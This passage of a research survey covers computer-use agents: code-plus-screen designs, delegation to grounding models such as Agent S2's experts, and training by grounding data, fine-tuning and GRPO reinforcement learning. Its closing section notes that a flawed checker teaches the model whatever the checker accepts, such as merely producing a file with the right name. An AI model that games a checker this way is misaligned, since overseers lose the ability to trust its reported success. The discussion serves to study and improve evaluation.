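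HCU has one model control every channel, while other designs give the screen to one agent and code to another. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents: an orchestrator that divides up the task, a programmer that writes scripts, and an operator that uses the mouse and keyboard. The programmer and operator each work on one subtask at a time. When either finishes, the orchestrator receives a short summary and a screenshot, and the harness clears that agent's memory.

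On OSWorld, the programmer, which writes code, completed 35.73% of tasks alone. The operator, which works through the screen, completed 50.68% alone, and the full team completed 60.76%. The programmer averaged only 1.14 steps per completed task, compared with 11.20 for the operator. The team averaged 10.15, so adding code improved success more than it shortened the work. The absolute scores come from 2025 models and are out of date.

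StateAct, the system from Yang and colleagues, relies much more on code. Its main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse. It first looks for where a program stores its data, such as a calendar file or a mail database, and changes the data there. If it finds no way to do this, or if the job is visual, it calls a separate screen agent, which happened on only 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. Another agent handles web pages through the DOM.

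Before StateAct finishes, a separate checker inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. In one task, it found that the calendar held only 8 of the 14 events the user wanted. It is much worse at spotting wrong values. It let through 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct earned a partial score of 61.6% and fully completed 26.9% of tasks, compared with 54.8% and 20.6% for the same model working from screenshots. It also cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. On OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are shorter, it led by only about one point. Yang and colleagues argue that direct access helps more on long tasks because small misreadings of the screen add up over hundreds of steps.

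A version with only a command line reached a partial score of 45.9%, well below the screenshot agent. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that code alone isn't enough. But this version also lacked the web agent and the final checker, so losing the screen explains only part of the drop.

Another of their tests supports using a separate agent for the screen. When they gave the main agent direct control of the mouse and blocked the screen agent, the partial score fell to 51.3%. One likely reason is that a separate agent keeps long series of screenshots out of the main agent's context. But the main agent then depends on the screen agent's summary and may miss details left out of it. HCU's results show that newer models can manage all the channels themselves, but nobody has yet compared the two designs with the same model and tools.

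### Commands made for agents

A third approach replaces general-purpose code with commands for common jobs. Browser agents already had a version of this in *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent explores websites and turns functions such as searching and sorting into single commands. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classified-ads site, the agent calls one search command with a category and a sort order instead of taking more than eight steps on the page.

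*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to the desktop with 158 commands for seven programs. The commands use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. At every step, the agent could call a command or use the mouse and keyboard. Installing a VS Code extension takes at least four steps on the screen but only one command.

The commands most helped models that were weak at operating the screen. OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Offering more commands could lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when the harness listed all 158 commands instead of only those for the current program. Combining commands was also hard. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded only 16.7% of the time on tasks that needed four rounds of commands, though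 it never succeeded on them with the screen alone.

Jia and colleagues also report that the best "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%, but this mostly reflects failed tasks. The rate counts a task only if the agent both made the expected choice between commands and screen and completed the task. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best rate, completed 43.3% of tasks, so it made the expected choice on about 84% of its successes. The low rate is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models use commands too little.

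The usual weakness of ready-made commands is that some are missing. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave screen agents and command agents the same 440 tasks in 18 programs, with the same starting files and checks. The command agents were limited to a fixed set of commands and couldn't write code to edit the results. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of tasks, and the best command agent 48.2%. In a sample of 80 failures by the command agent, 94% came from missing or faulty commands. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the command set, success rose to 69.3%. They used the benchmark's checks to find the gaps, so 69.3% is an estimate of what complete commands could achieve, not what users could expect today.

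In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) asked what makes a programming interface easy for an agent to use. They gave the same tasks to the same models in four releases of each of six programs, from old to new. In all 12 combinations of model and program, results were better with the newest release than with the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One QGIS task required a map with national income divided into equal intervals. In the oldest release, the agent had to build 11 ranges by hand and failed after 33 turns. The newest release has a single function for equal intervals, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

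From such cases, Wu and colleagues identify three useful properties. An agent should be able to find the right operation easily, each operation should match one thing a user wants, and the agent should be able to read back whatever it has changed. Newer releases improved on the first two but not the third. QGIS, for example, has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that reads it.

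They then built a system that generates commands from an installed program. It lists the program's operations, tries them, and keeps a command only if its effect is still there after saving and reopening the file. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads it. Later, it combines sequences that recur across tasks into single commands, such as the five QGIS operations that produce a printable map with a legend, scale bar and title.

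| Interface, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The programs' own programming interfaces | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| Generated commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| Generated commands plus packaged sequences | 74.5% | 21,200 |

Each task counts as complete if any of three attempts succeeds. The large saving in tokens comes with a modest gain in success. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the reading commands, success with the generated commands fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, which strongly supports letting agents check their work.

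Generated commands are also limited by how much of a program they cover. In the design program FreeCAD, success fell from 96.8% with the program's own interface to 77.4% with the generated commands. Many FreeCAD operations work only after the user has prepared certain linked objects, and the system had trouble recreating those conditions. Generating the commands also took 17 to 36 hours per program. That may be worthwhile for software a company uses every day, but probably not for a program an agent opens once.

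### The case for pixels alone

The argument for using only the screen is that nobody has to write commands, expose controls or document a file format for the agent. Cua lists games, canvas programs and remote desktops among those without a useful accessibility tree. On a remote desktop, the agent's own computer receives little more than video of another machine's screen, so local code and accessibility tools can't reach the other machine's programs.

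Screen agents also perform more evenly across programs. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen agent's success rate ranged from 43% to 88% across 12 kinds of work, while the best command agent's ranged from 10% to 100%. A company that doesn't know which programs its agent will meet may prefer the screen agent for its narrower range. In layout, photo editing and other visual work, the user also cares about how the result looks, so the agent has to look at it anyway.

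But poor accessibility support is a weak reason to limit an agent to the screen. Liu and colleagues' Tactile tries the accessibility tree first, then text recognition, then the raw image. In tests with Codex on Mac tasks, it raised success from 45.2% to 55.3% in programs that exposed their controls well, and from 27.8% to 33.3% in those that didn't. An agent that can see the screen loses little by having other routes, provided it can detect when one has failed.

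Software can also add some structure to a bare screenshot. Cua offers an optional extension that uses small local models, including OmniParser's icon detector, to mark text, icons and controls in the image. The agent then chooses a labelled region instead of guessing coordinates. Analysing one screenshot takes about 2 to 9 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the operating system, so Cua recommends the extension only when the agent has no other information about what is on the screen.

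## How does a general agent call a task-specific model?

A general agent calls a task-specific model the way it calls any other tool. It writes the tool's name and a few arguments, the harness runs the model on them, and the result appears in the agent's next observation. The hard part is choosing the arguments. For example, a model that finds buttons usually receives one phrase and a screenshot, so it has no information about the user's goal unless the phrase includes it.

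### Jobs an agent can hand over

| Job | What the called model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking page elements | The task, the actions so far and the page's elements | A score for each element, from which the harness makes a shortlist |
| Locating a target | A screenshot and a description of the target | Screen coordinates |
| Reading text in an image | A screenshot, sometimes with a phrase to look for | The text and its position |
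| Editing structured data | Cell names and their new values | The edited cells |
| Domain work, such as transcribing speech or outlining the objects in a photo | An audio file or an image | A transcript, or the outline of each object |
| Checking results | Screenshots, or a record of what the agent did | A verdict, or a choice between several attempts |

Some of these jobs don't need a task-specific model. An ordinary program can edit a spreadsheet, and the checker is often another general model with narrow instructions. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, for example, GPT-5 reads short accounts of up to ten attempts at a task and returns the number of the best one.

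### One call from start to finish

Before the task begins, the harness gives the general model a description of each tool: its name, what it does, and which arguments it takes. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026), this description follows a fixed schema, so software can check a call before running it. The survey also describes such a tool as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next.

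Suppose the user who has moved house also wants the new street entered in an address-book program. The contact card has two text boxes labelled "Street", one for home and one for work. In the trace below, the `click` tool and its arguments come from Agent S2, a desktop agent described later in this section. The contact card and the coordinates are invented.

| Step | From | To | What passes between them |
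|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | General model | The goal, a screenshot and the tool description: `click(element_description, num_clicks, button_type, hold_keys)` |
| 2 | General model | Harness | `click("the Street text box", 1, "left", [])` |
| 3 | Harness | Grounding model | The screenshot and "the Street text box" |
| 4 | Grounding model | Harness | (640, 512) |
| 5 | Harness | General model | A new screenshot, with the cursor in the Street box under "Work" |
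| 6 | General model | Harness | `click("the Street text box under the heading Home", 1, "left", [])` |
| 7 | Harness | Grounding model | The new screenshot and the longer description |
| 8 | Grounding model | Harness | (640, 298) |
| 9 | Harness | General model | A new screenshot, with the cursor in the Street box under "Home" |

The general model never receives the coordinates. It judges each call by what happened on the screen, then accepts the result, repeats the call or rewords the description. Repeating the same call makes sense if a window was slow to open. After step 5, the same call would probably fail again, because the grounding model would get the same words and almost the same picture, with no record of its mistake. The general model therefore adds the heading to its description, and after step 9 it accepts the result and types the street.

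This mistake was harmless because clicking in a text box changes nothing. Agent S2 also has a `type` tool that finds a box and can overwrite its contents in one action. If the general model had used that tool in step 2, it would have replaced the work address before it could detect the error.

A model given a longer job needs to return more than a pair of coordinates. The agent in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* can pass a job to a coding agent, which writes and runs scripts for up to 20 steps. The coding agent then returns a report with its reason for stopping (`DONE`, `FAIL` or `BUDGET_EXHAUSTED`), a summary, the full record of code and output, and a list of things to check, such as whether a file now has 12 new rows.

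`DONE` reports only the coding agent's own judgment that it has finished, so the calling agent is instructed to check the files on screen, after closing and reopening any program that still shows the old version. This handover can also fail. In one recorded attempt to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", the calling agent couldn't confirm the coding agent's changes, wrongly concluded that they had failed, and tried to redo the job with the mouse.

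### How browser agents divided the work

The first web agents to use this division needed it because pages were too long for the models of the time. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, where the average page had 1,135 elements. Their agent, MindAct, worked in two stages:

1. A language model called DeBERTa, with only 86 million parameters, scored every element. Its input was the task, the earlier actions, and the element's text, attributes and neighbours in the DOM. The harness kept the 50 elements with the highest scores.
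2. A larger model chose from these in groups of five, each with a "none of these" option. The harness regrouped the chosen elements and asked again until one was left, which could take 13 questions for a single click.

The smallest version of the larger model picked the right element 43.6% of the time when it answered a multiple-choice question, compared with 20.2% when it had to write the element out. These figures are for new tasks on websites that the models had seen in training.

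The shortlist also limited the larger model, which could choose correctly only when the right element was on it. That was true in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on how unfamiliar the website was. The average task took 7.3 actions, so if the misses were independent, only about 31% to 42% of tasks would have the right element on every shortlist. The best version of MindAct got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites, and no version completed more than 7.1% of tasks. In later experiments, *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) found that MindAct's shortlisting step significantly lowered performance.

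*A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (Gur, Furuta et al., 2023) introduces WebAgent, which reverses the usual roles. Its specialised model, HTML-T5, plans the steps, and a general model with 540 billion parameters, Flan-U-PaLM, carries out each one by writing code.

HTML-T5 was trained on a large collection of web pages to fill in missing stretches of HTML. At each step, it read the user's request, the steps so far and the page, then wrote the next instruction and listed the reference numbers of the relevant page elements. In a search for a home to rent, for example, the instruction might be "type in 7500 into max rent". Flan-U-PaLM received only that instruction, the listed parts of the page and a few general examples of code, and wrote a short Python program to type the number.

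Gur and colleagues tested WebAgent with 20 requests on each of three real websites, and also removed HTML-T5's two jobs separately:

| What HTML-T5 did | Property site | Social media site | Map site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Flan-U-PaLM planned alone) | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Planned only | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Selected page elements only | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Both | 65% | 70% | 80% |

With 20 requests per site, each request changes the score by five points, but the gain from doing both jobs is far too large to be noise. One likely reason for the gain is that a plan helps little if the code-writing model receives the wrong part of the page.

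The comparison doesn't show that specialised models plan better in general, because HTML-T5 also had the advantages of practice and feedback. Gur and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 230 to 410 recorded tasks from each of the same websites, while Flan-U-PaLM had no such training. When Flan-U-PaLM planned alone, it wrote its plan without seeing how the pages changed.

### Choosing among many models

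MindAct and WebAgent each had one helper with a fixed job. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, proposed a general scheme in which a language model could call any suitable model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The controller, such as ChatGPT, splits the request into tasks. It writes each as a structured record with a type, a number, the tasks it depends on and its arguments. For example, `{"task": "pose-detection", "id": 0, "dep": [-1], "args": {"image": "e3.jpg"}}` asks for the pose of a person in a picture, and `-1` means that it depends on no other task.
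2. **Model selection.** The harness finds models for that type of task and keeps the most downloaded ones. The controller reads their descriptions and picks one.
3. **Execution.** The harness runs the chosen models, in parallel where possible. If one task needs another's output, its arguments contain a placeholder, which the harness replaces with the actual file or text.
4. **Response.** The controller reads all the results and writes an answer to the user.

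In one example, a user asked HuggingGPT for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in an existing photo, and a spoken description of it. HuggingGPT planned six tasks, including pose detection, image generation, captioning and speech synthesis. The image generator had to run after the pose detector because it needed the pose as input.

Human judges assessed HuggingGPT on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as controller, 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices passed a basic check, but only 63% of the requests succeeded. Vicuna-13b, a much smaller controller, succeeded on 16% with the same models, so those models were of little use without a controller that could plan.

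Shen and colleagues also note that requests are slow because each needs several calls to the controller, that the controller sometimes breaks the required format, and that descriptions of many models don't fit in its context. Choosing candidates by downloads shortens the list, but a popular model isn't necessarily the most accurate one for the user's file.

### Agent S2: one worker and three grounding experts

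Agent S2 (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of delegation to the desktop. A manager plans, a worker chooses actions, and three "grounding experts" determine exactly where or how to perform them. One general model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, serves as both manager and worker. Xie and colleagues list such systems on the OSWorld leaderboard as "agentic frameworks", separately from single models.

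The worker sees only screenshots and the history of its actions. It selects an expert by selecting an action:

- **Visual expert.** For a click, the worker describes the target in words. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate screens, receives the description and the screenshot and returns coordinates.
- **Text expert.** To select a passage, the worker calls `highlight_text_span` with the passage's first and last words. Tesseract, an optical character recognition (OCR) program that reads text in images, finds both phrases and returns the coordinates where the selection starts and ends.
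- **Spreadsheet expert.** To change cells, the worker calls `set_cell_values` with a list such as `{"C2": "9.99", "C3": "4.50"}`. A program writes the values through LibreOffice's programming interface, so nothing has to find the cells on the screen.

The text expert exists because visual models struggled to place the cursor exactly at the edge of a word. In one recorded task, the worker first tried to select a paragraph through the visual expert, then switched to the text expert. Spreadsheets cause a different problem because cells can be any size and move when the user scrolls.

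#### Revising the plan after each subgoal

For the user who has moved house, the manager's first plan might have three subgoals: find the new address in the tenancy agreement, change it in the letter, and correct the subscriptions spreadsheet. The worker receives only the first. It acts until it reports success or failure, and the manager then writes a new list for the rest of the job:

$$\left(I,\ \{g'_1, g'_2, \ldots, g'_n\},\ o_t\right) \longrightarrow \{g''_2, g''_3, \ldots, g''_n\}$$

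Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $g'_1$ to $g'_n$ are the old subgoals, $o_t$ is the latest screenshot, and $g''_2$ onwards are the new subgoals. If the letter turns out to be read-only, for example, the manager can add a subgoal to save an editable copy. Agashe and colleagues call this proactive planning. A reactive planner would keep its original subgoals until one failed.

#### What Agent S2 achieved

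These were Agent S2's results on OSWorld in 2025, alongside those of single models:

| Agent | At most 15 steps | At most 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 34.5% |

Agent S2 did better than either of its two main models alone, which suggests that they had complementary strengths. But it also had a manager and a store of past experience and information from the web, so delegation may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI's agent, a single model, came within two points of Agent S2 at 50 steps, so similar scores were possible without dividing the work.

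Agashe and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, the mixture of grounding experts raised success from 33.85% to 38.46%, and proactive planning scored 6.15 points higher than reactive planning. These gains are only three and four extra successes, respectively, so they are weak evidence that either part helps.

Tests of individual experts gave similar results. On tasks where the worker had used the expert in question, removing the text expert cut the share of completed subtasks from 70.6% to 65.2%, and removing the spreadsheet expert cut it from 73.7% to 69.4%. Agashe and colleagues also tried different models as the visual expert, and two with only 7 billion parameters gave better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2025, a much smaller model could be better than a leading general model at finding a described target.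 When delegation is worthwhile today depends partly on whether that is still true.

Planning errors were the most common cause of Agent S2's remaining failures, ahead of grounding errors. The same research group later improved the system by removing the manager rather than refining it. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* reports that Agent S2 with GPT-5 scored 48.8% on OSWorld with the manager and 57.9% without it. Removing it also cut the average number of model calls per task from 74 to 41 and more than halved the time.

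According to that paper, the reason is that newer models can maintain a short plan while they act, whereas a separate manager's subgoals can go out of date. GPT-5 no longer needed a second copy of itself to plan. This result isn't evidence against the grounding experts, which do a different job from the model that calls them.

### The problem of describing a target

An agent that delegates grounding has to describe its target in words, and the other model may misread the description even when a person wouldn't. A single model that both chooses a target and locates it doesn't need a description.

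Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, measured how much the wording matters. They took 564 interface elements, each with an existing description, and had GPT-4o write three more descriptions of each. People checked that all four meant the same thing and fitted only one element. The table shows how often two small models found the element:

| Model | Original description | At least one of the four | All four |
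|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, success depended on the wording of the description for 17.4% of the elements, so rephrasing is a sensible response to a miss. If a planner detected every miss and tried all four descriptions, this model's success rate would rise from 65.3% to 73.4%. The model would still miss the other 26.6% of elements.

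Shi and colleagues trained BiGrounder-4B, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, to describe elements as well as find them. It depends less on the wording, though the gap is still 14.8 points. On complete tasks in OSWorld, with GPT-4o as the planner, replacing Qwen3-VL-4B with BiGrounder-4B raised the success rate from 40.2% to 42.8%.

Some misreadings occur because the description is incomplete. In one example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model that had to click the "First Name" text box clicked the label above it instead. Another model, told to click "Egypt", chose the arrow beside the word because it interpreted the instruction as a request to open a menu. A third, told to click the button above a date, identified a heart-shaped button and made up a reason for the click, which was to save a cooking activity to the user's favourites. A grounding model that receives only the description has to infer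 the planner's reason for the click.

The planner lacks information too, because it can't tell from a pair of coordinates whether the grounding model found a clear match or guessed. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) found that grounding models often return a location even when the target doesn't exist. For example, if the description places a piece of text in the upper right corner but it is in the upper left, a model may point to the upper right anyway. The planner then has to discover the mistake from the next screenshot, after the harness has clicked.

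Letting the called model answer "not found" would help only if it used that answer well. MindAct's larger model could choose "none of these" for each group of elements. When Deng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in that role, it chose the right element only about 20% of the time. One possible reason they give is that it chose "none of these" too often, on the grounds that the whole task couldn't be finished on the current page.

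Agents can reduce these losses by passing on more context. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* instructs the calling agent not to reword the user's request when it hands the whole task to the coding agent. The coding agent also receives the current screenshot, so it can see which file is open. A grounding model could likewise receive the goal or the last few actions along with the description, but it might misread the extra text.

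The planner also needs a description of what each task-specific model can do. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent that planned, reviewed and acted with all the information in one place. In one test setting, the team did worse. The paper attributes the loss either to dividing the work or to the team's planner not having the tool descriptions, but the experiment can't separate the two. The agents in that study served customers rather than operating desktops, but a desktop planner can have the same gap. If it isn't told that a text expert exists, it will keep using the visual expert to find the edge of a word.

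## How are task-specific models for computer use trained?

Developers train these models in up to three stages. They first teach a general model where things are on the screen, then have it imitate recordings of finished tasks, and finally let it attempt tasks while an automatic check scores the results. A grounding model may need only the first stage. Models that carry out whole tasks usually go through the later stages too.

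| Stage | One training example | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A screenshot, an instruction and the target's position | Pointing to the right place |
| Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories | The task, the history, the current screenshot and the next action in a successful recording | The recorded action |
| Reinforcement learning | A task, a starting state and a program that checks the result | Whatever the model did in successful attempts |

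### Learning to point

In a grounding example, $I$ is the screenshot, $q$ is an instruction such as "Switch the file manager to list view", and $y$ is the correct answer as text, for instance `pyautogui.click(x=0.4120, y=0.0875)`, with coordinates as fractions of the screen. The usual objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, I, q)\right]$$

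$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.34.

Tests use a more forgiving rule. A predicted point $\hat{p}_i$ counts as correct if it lands anywhere in the visible region $V_i$ of the target:

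$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i \in V_i]$$

A click three pixels from the recorded one may work just as well, but the loss still treats it as a different answer.

### How DeskForge builds and labels desktops

Labelling screenshots by hand is slow. Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *DeskForge*, instead generate the desktops along with their labels:

1. A specification selects real Linux programs, their contents, the position and stacking of their windows, a visual theme and a screen resolution. Some themes imitate Windows or macOS.
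2. The software combines the accessibility tree, the screenshot and the window positions. The window positions show how much of a button another window covers, and only the exposed part counts as a correct place to click.
3. The software clicks controls without any task in mind and saves the screen before and after each click.
4. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, looks at both screens and writes an instruction that the click would satisfy, in three different wordings. It can decline if the click had no clear purpose.

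The model being trained receives only the screen from before the click. The screen from after the click is included to help Qwen3.6-27B identify what an unlabelled icon does.

The resulting collection contains 1.2 million labelled observations from 19 programs, with an average of 132 elements per observation. About 91% of the observations involve at least two programs. The largest batch ran 1,500 desktops at once and captured about 796,000 observations in 9.4 hours. Automatic checks discarded 4.7% of all captures. A human reviewer then judged 99.8% of 16,487 sampled labels and 97.8% of 180 sampled instructions to be correct.

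The method depends on good accessibility trees, so Gurbuz and colleagues left out programs whose main view is a single drawing surface, where an agent most needs to find things from pixels alone.

### What 200,000 examples changed

Gurbuz and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 200,000 of these examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For testing, they held back three programs, one theme, one resolution, and new arrangements of programs used in training.

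| Model | Held-out DeskForge desktops, before | After | Five outside benchmarks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 12.3% | 85.1% | 18.8% | 43.7% |
| UI-R1-3B | 38.0% | 84.6% | 39.9% | 47.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.4% | 81.4% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.3% | 87.5% | 48.1% | 59.8% |

Training improved Qwen3.5-4B in all four held-out conditions: from 78.6% to 90.1% on new arrangements, from 74.0% to 87.4% on the new theme, from 76.1% to 87.5% on the new programs, and from 76.3% to 85.2% at the new resolution. The gain was largest on crowded screens, rising from 9.7 points with one program on the screen to 14.3 points with four or more.

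Gains on generated desktops can be a poor predictor of gains elsewhere. InternVL3.5-8B improved by 23 points on the held-out desktops but by only 1.5 points on the outside benchmarks, whose screenshots show real use. On OSWorld-G, one of these benchmarks, it found one more target out of 564. A held-out program is new to the model, but the model has already seen the surrounding desktop and the style of the instructions in training.

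The starting scores also depend heavily on the test settings. Gurbuz and colleagues measured the original Qwen3.5-4B at 30.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, and at 41.7% after training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Lite*, measured the same untrained model at 57.7%. One likely reason is that the DeskForge test shrinks screenshots to about 2.1 million pixels, while the CUA-Lite test supplies each one at its original resolution. The DeskForge comparison is still fair because the settings were the same before and after training, but a developer with a better harness might gain less from the training.

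The labels can also train a model that finds every element on a screen at once, as OmniParser does. On screenshots from another dataset, the DeskForge detector scored 62.2% and OmniParser's detector scored 58.6% on a measure that penalises both missed elements and false detections.

### A better pointer under the same planner

Gurbuz and colleagues also tested whether better grounding helps an agent finish tasks. They divided the work between a planner and a grounding model, as in Agent S2. Qwen3.6-27B was the planner in every run, and only the grounding model's parameters changed within each comparison.

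| Grounding model | WebArena-Infinity: tasks solved out of 119, before and after training | OpenApps: longer tasks solved out of 100, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 to 50 | 3 to 15 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37 to 44 | 4 to 11 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5 to 40 | 2 to 12 |
| UI-R1-3B | 30 to 37 | 7 to 12 |

In several recorded cases, the original and fine-tuned models received the same screenshot and description, and the original model's wrong click ruined the task. For example, it deleted a neighbouring item, or pressed the Cancel button beside the right one and lost what the agent had typed. If a task needed ten correct clicks and no mistake could be repaired, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 87.5% would raise the chance of success from about 7% to 26%.

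All eight comparisons show an improvement. Gains of five to seven tasks could partly be luck, since the planner's choices involve some randomness and the paper gives one count per model. The rise from 31 to 50 is harder to attribute to luck. Both sets of tasks use browser apps, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the training helps in desktop programs. Even the best combination failed 85 of the 100 longer tasks, and the results don't separate the planner's errors from the remaining grounding errors.

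### Imitating complete tasks

A model that runs the loop itself also has to decide what to do. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this from trajectories. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on a computer-use model of the same name, gives the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid c_t, w_{<k})\right]$$

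The formula is the grounding loss with a larger input and answer. The context $c_t$ contains the user's instruction, the history and the current screenshot. The tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the recorded reasoning and action at step $t$. A ten-step recording therefore provides ten training examples.

This loss gives an unnecessary detour the same weight as a click essential to the task, and it doesn't measure whether the task succeeded. Developers therefore filter the recordings before training. UI-Mate's filter keeps a trajectory only if the screenshots and actions provide evidence of every result the user asked for.

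CUA-Lite improves a small model by training it on a stronger model's recordings. Zhou and colleagues collected GPT-5.5's trajectories, kept those that passed their task's automatic check, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 5,000 desktop, 2,000 web and 1,000 phone examples.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Desktop | WebVoyager | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 27.1% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Trained on actions without reasoning | 37.2% | 48.7% | 21.4% |
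| Trained on actions with reasoning | 44.8% | 60.0% | 26.8% |

The reasoning was only one line per step, but leaving it out lowered scores by 5 to 11 points. On the same desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 67.9% in a separate run. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the student's family with nearly seven times as many parameters, scored 44.9% without this training, almost the same as the trained 4B model.

Zhou and colleagues describe separate data and settings for each of the three environments, so the table most likely reports three fine-tuned copies of the model rather than one trained on all three. If so, the results can't show whether training on desktop tasks helps with web tasks, or vice versa. The desktop and phone tests also use the same applications that the model trained on. The WebVoyager score covers 128 tasks on offline copies of the websites, so it isn't comparable with scores from live sites.

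Image size also affected the trained model's score, which fell from 44.8% to 36.9% with desktop screenshots of 1280 × 720 pixels instead of 1920 × 1080.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Imitation can only teach what the recordings contain. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The most common method in recent work is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

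$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes the responses in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model tries four times to correct the addresses in a spreadsheet of subscriptions, and only the shortest attempt succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

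| Attempt | Turns | Reward | GRPO advantage | UI-Mate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.9 |
| B | 20 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.1 |
| C | 30 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.1 |
| D | 40 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.1 |

The last column corrects for the length of the attempts. Every turn in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the 90 failed turns here would outweigh the 10 successful ones. UI-Mate instead subtracts the average reward weighted by turns, $\sum T_i R_i / \sum T_i = 10/100 = 0.1$, where $T_i$ is the number of turns, so the positive and negative advantages each total 9 in magnitude. UI-Mate doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that can magnify small differences when nearly all the attempts end the same way.

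If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The choice of tasks is therefore critical. When Zhou and colleagues applied GRPO to the same collection of desktop tasks that had supplied the recordings, the model's score on held-out tasks didn't rise. They suspect the model had already learned what it could from those tasks. Training on 814 new LibreOffice tasks raised its score on 117 held-out LibreOffice tasks from 32.8% to 38.6%. On WebVoyager, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 60.0% to 72.8%.

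Training also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. *UI-Mate* uses the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} M_k \min\left(\rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_k\right)\right]$$

$A_k$ is the advantage assigned to token $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the attempt took place. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt no longer increases the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was during the attempt. $M_k$ is 0 for tokens whose probabilities have changed too much for the old attempt to be reliable for training, and 1 for the rest.

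A single reward for a whole attempt still credits mistakes along with good decisions. UI-Mate can use a teacher model to mark the steps that made progress or caused a failure, then focus training on those steps without changing the reward for the whole task.

### When the check is wrong

Reinforcement learning trains the model to satisfy a checker, so an error in the checker becomes part of what the model learns. The checker should at least reject the starting state and accept a known correct result. These two tests aren't enough, because a checker that only looks for a file with the right name could pass both.

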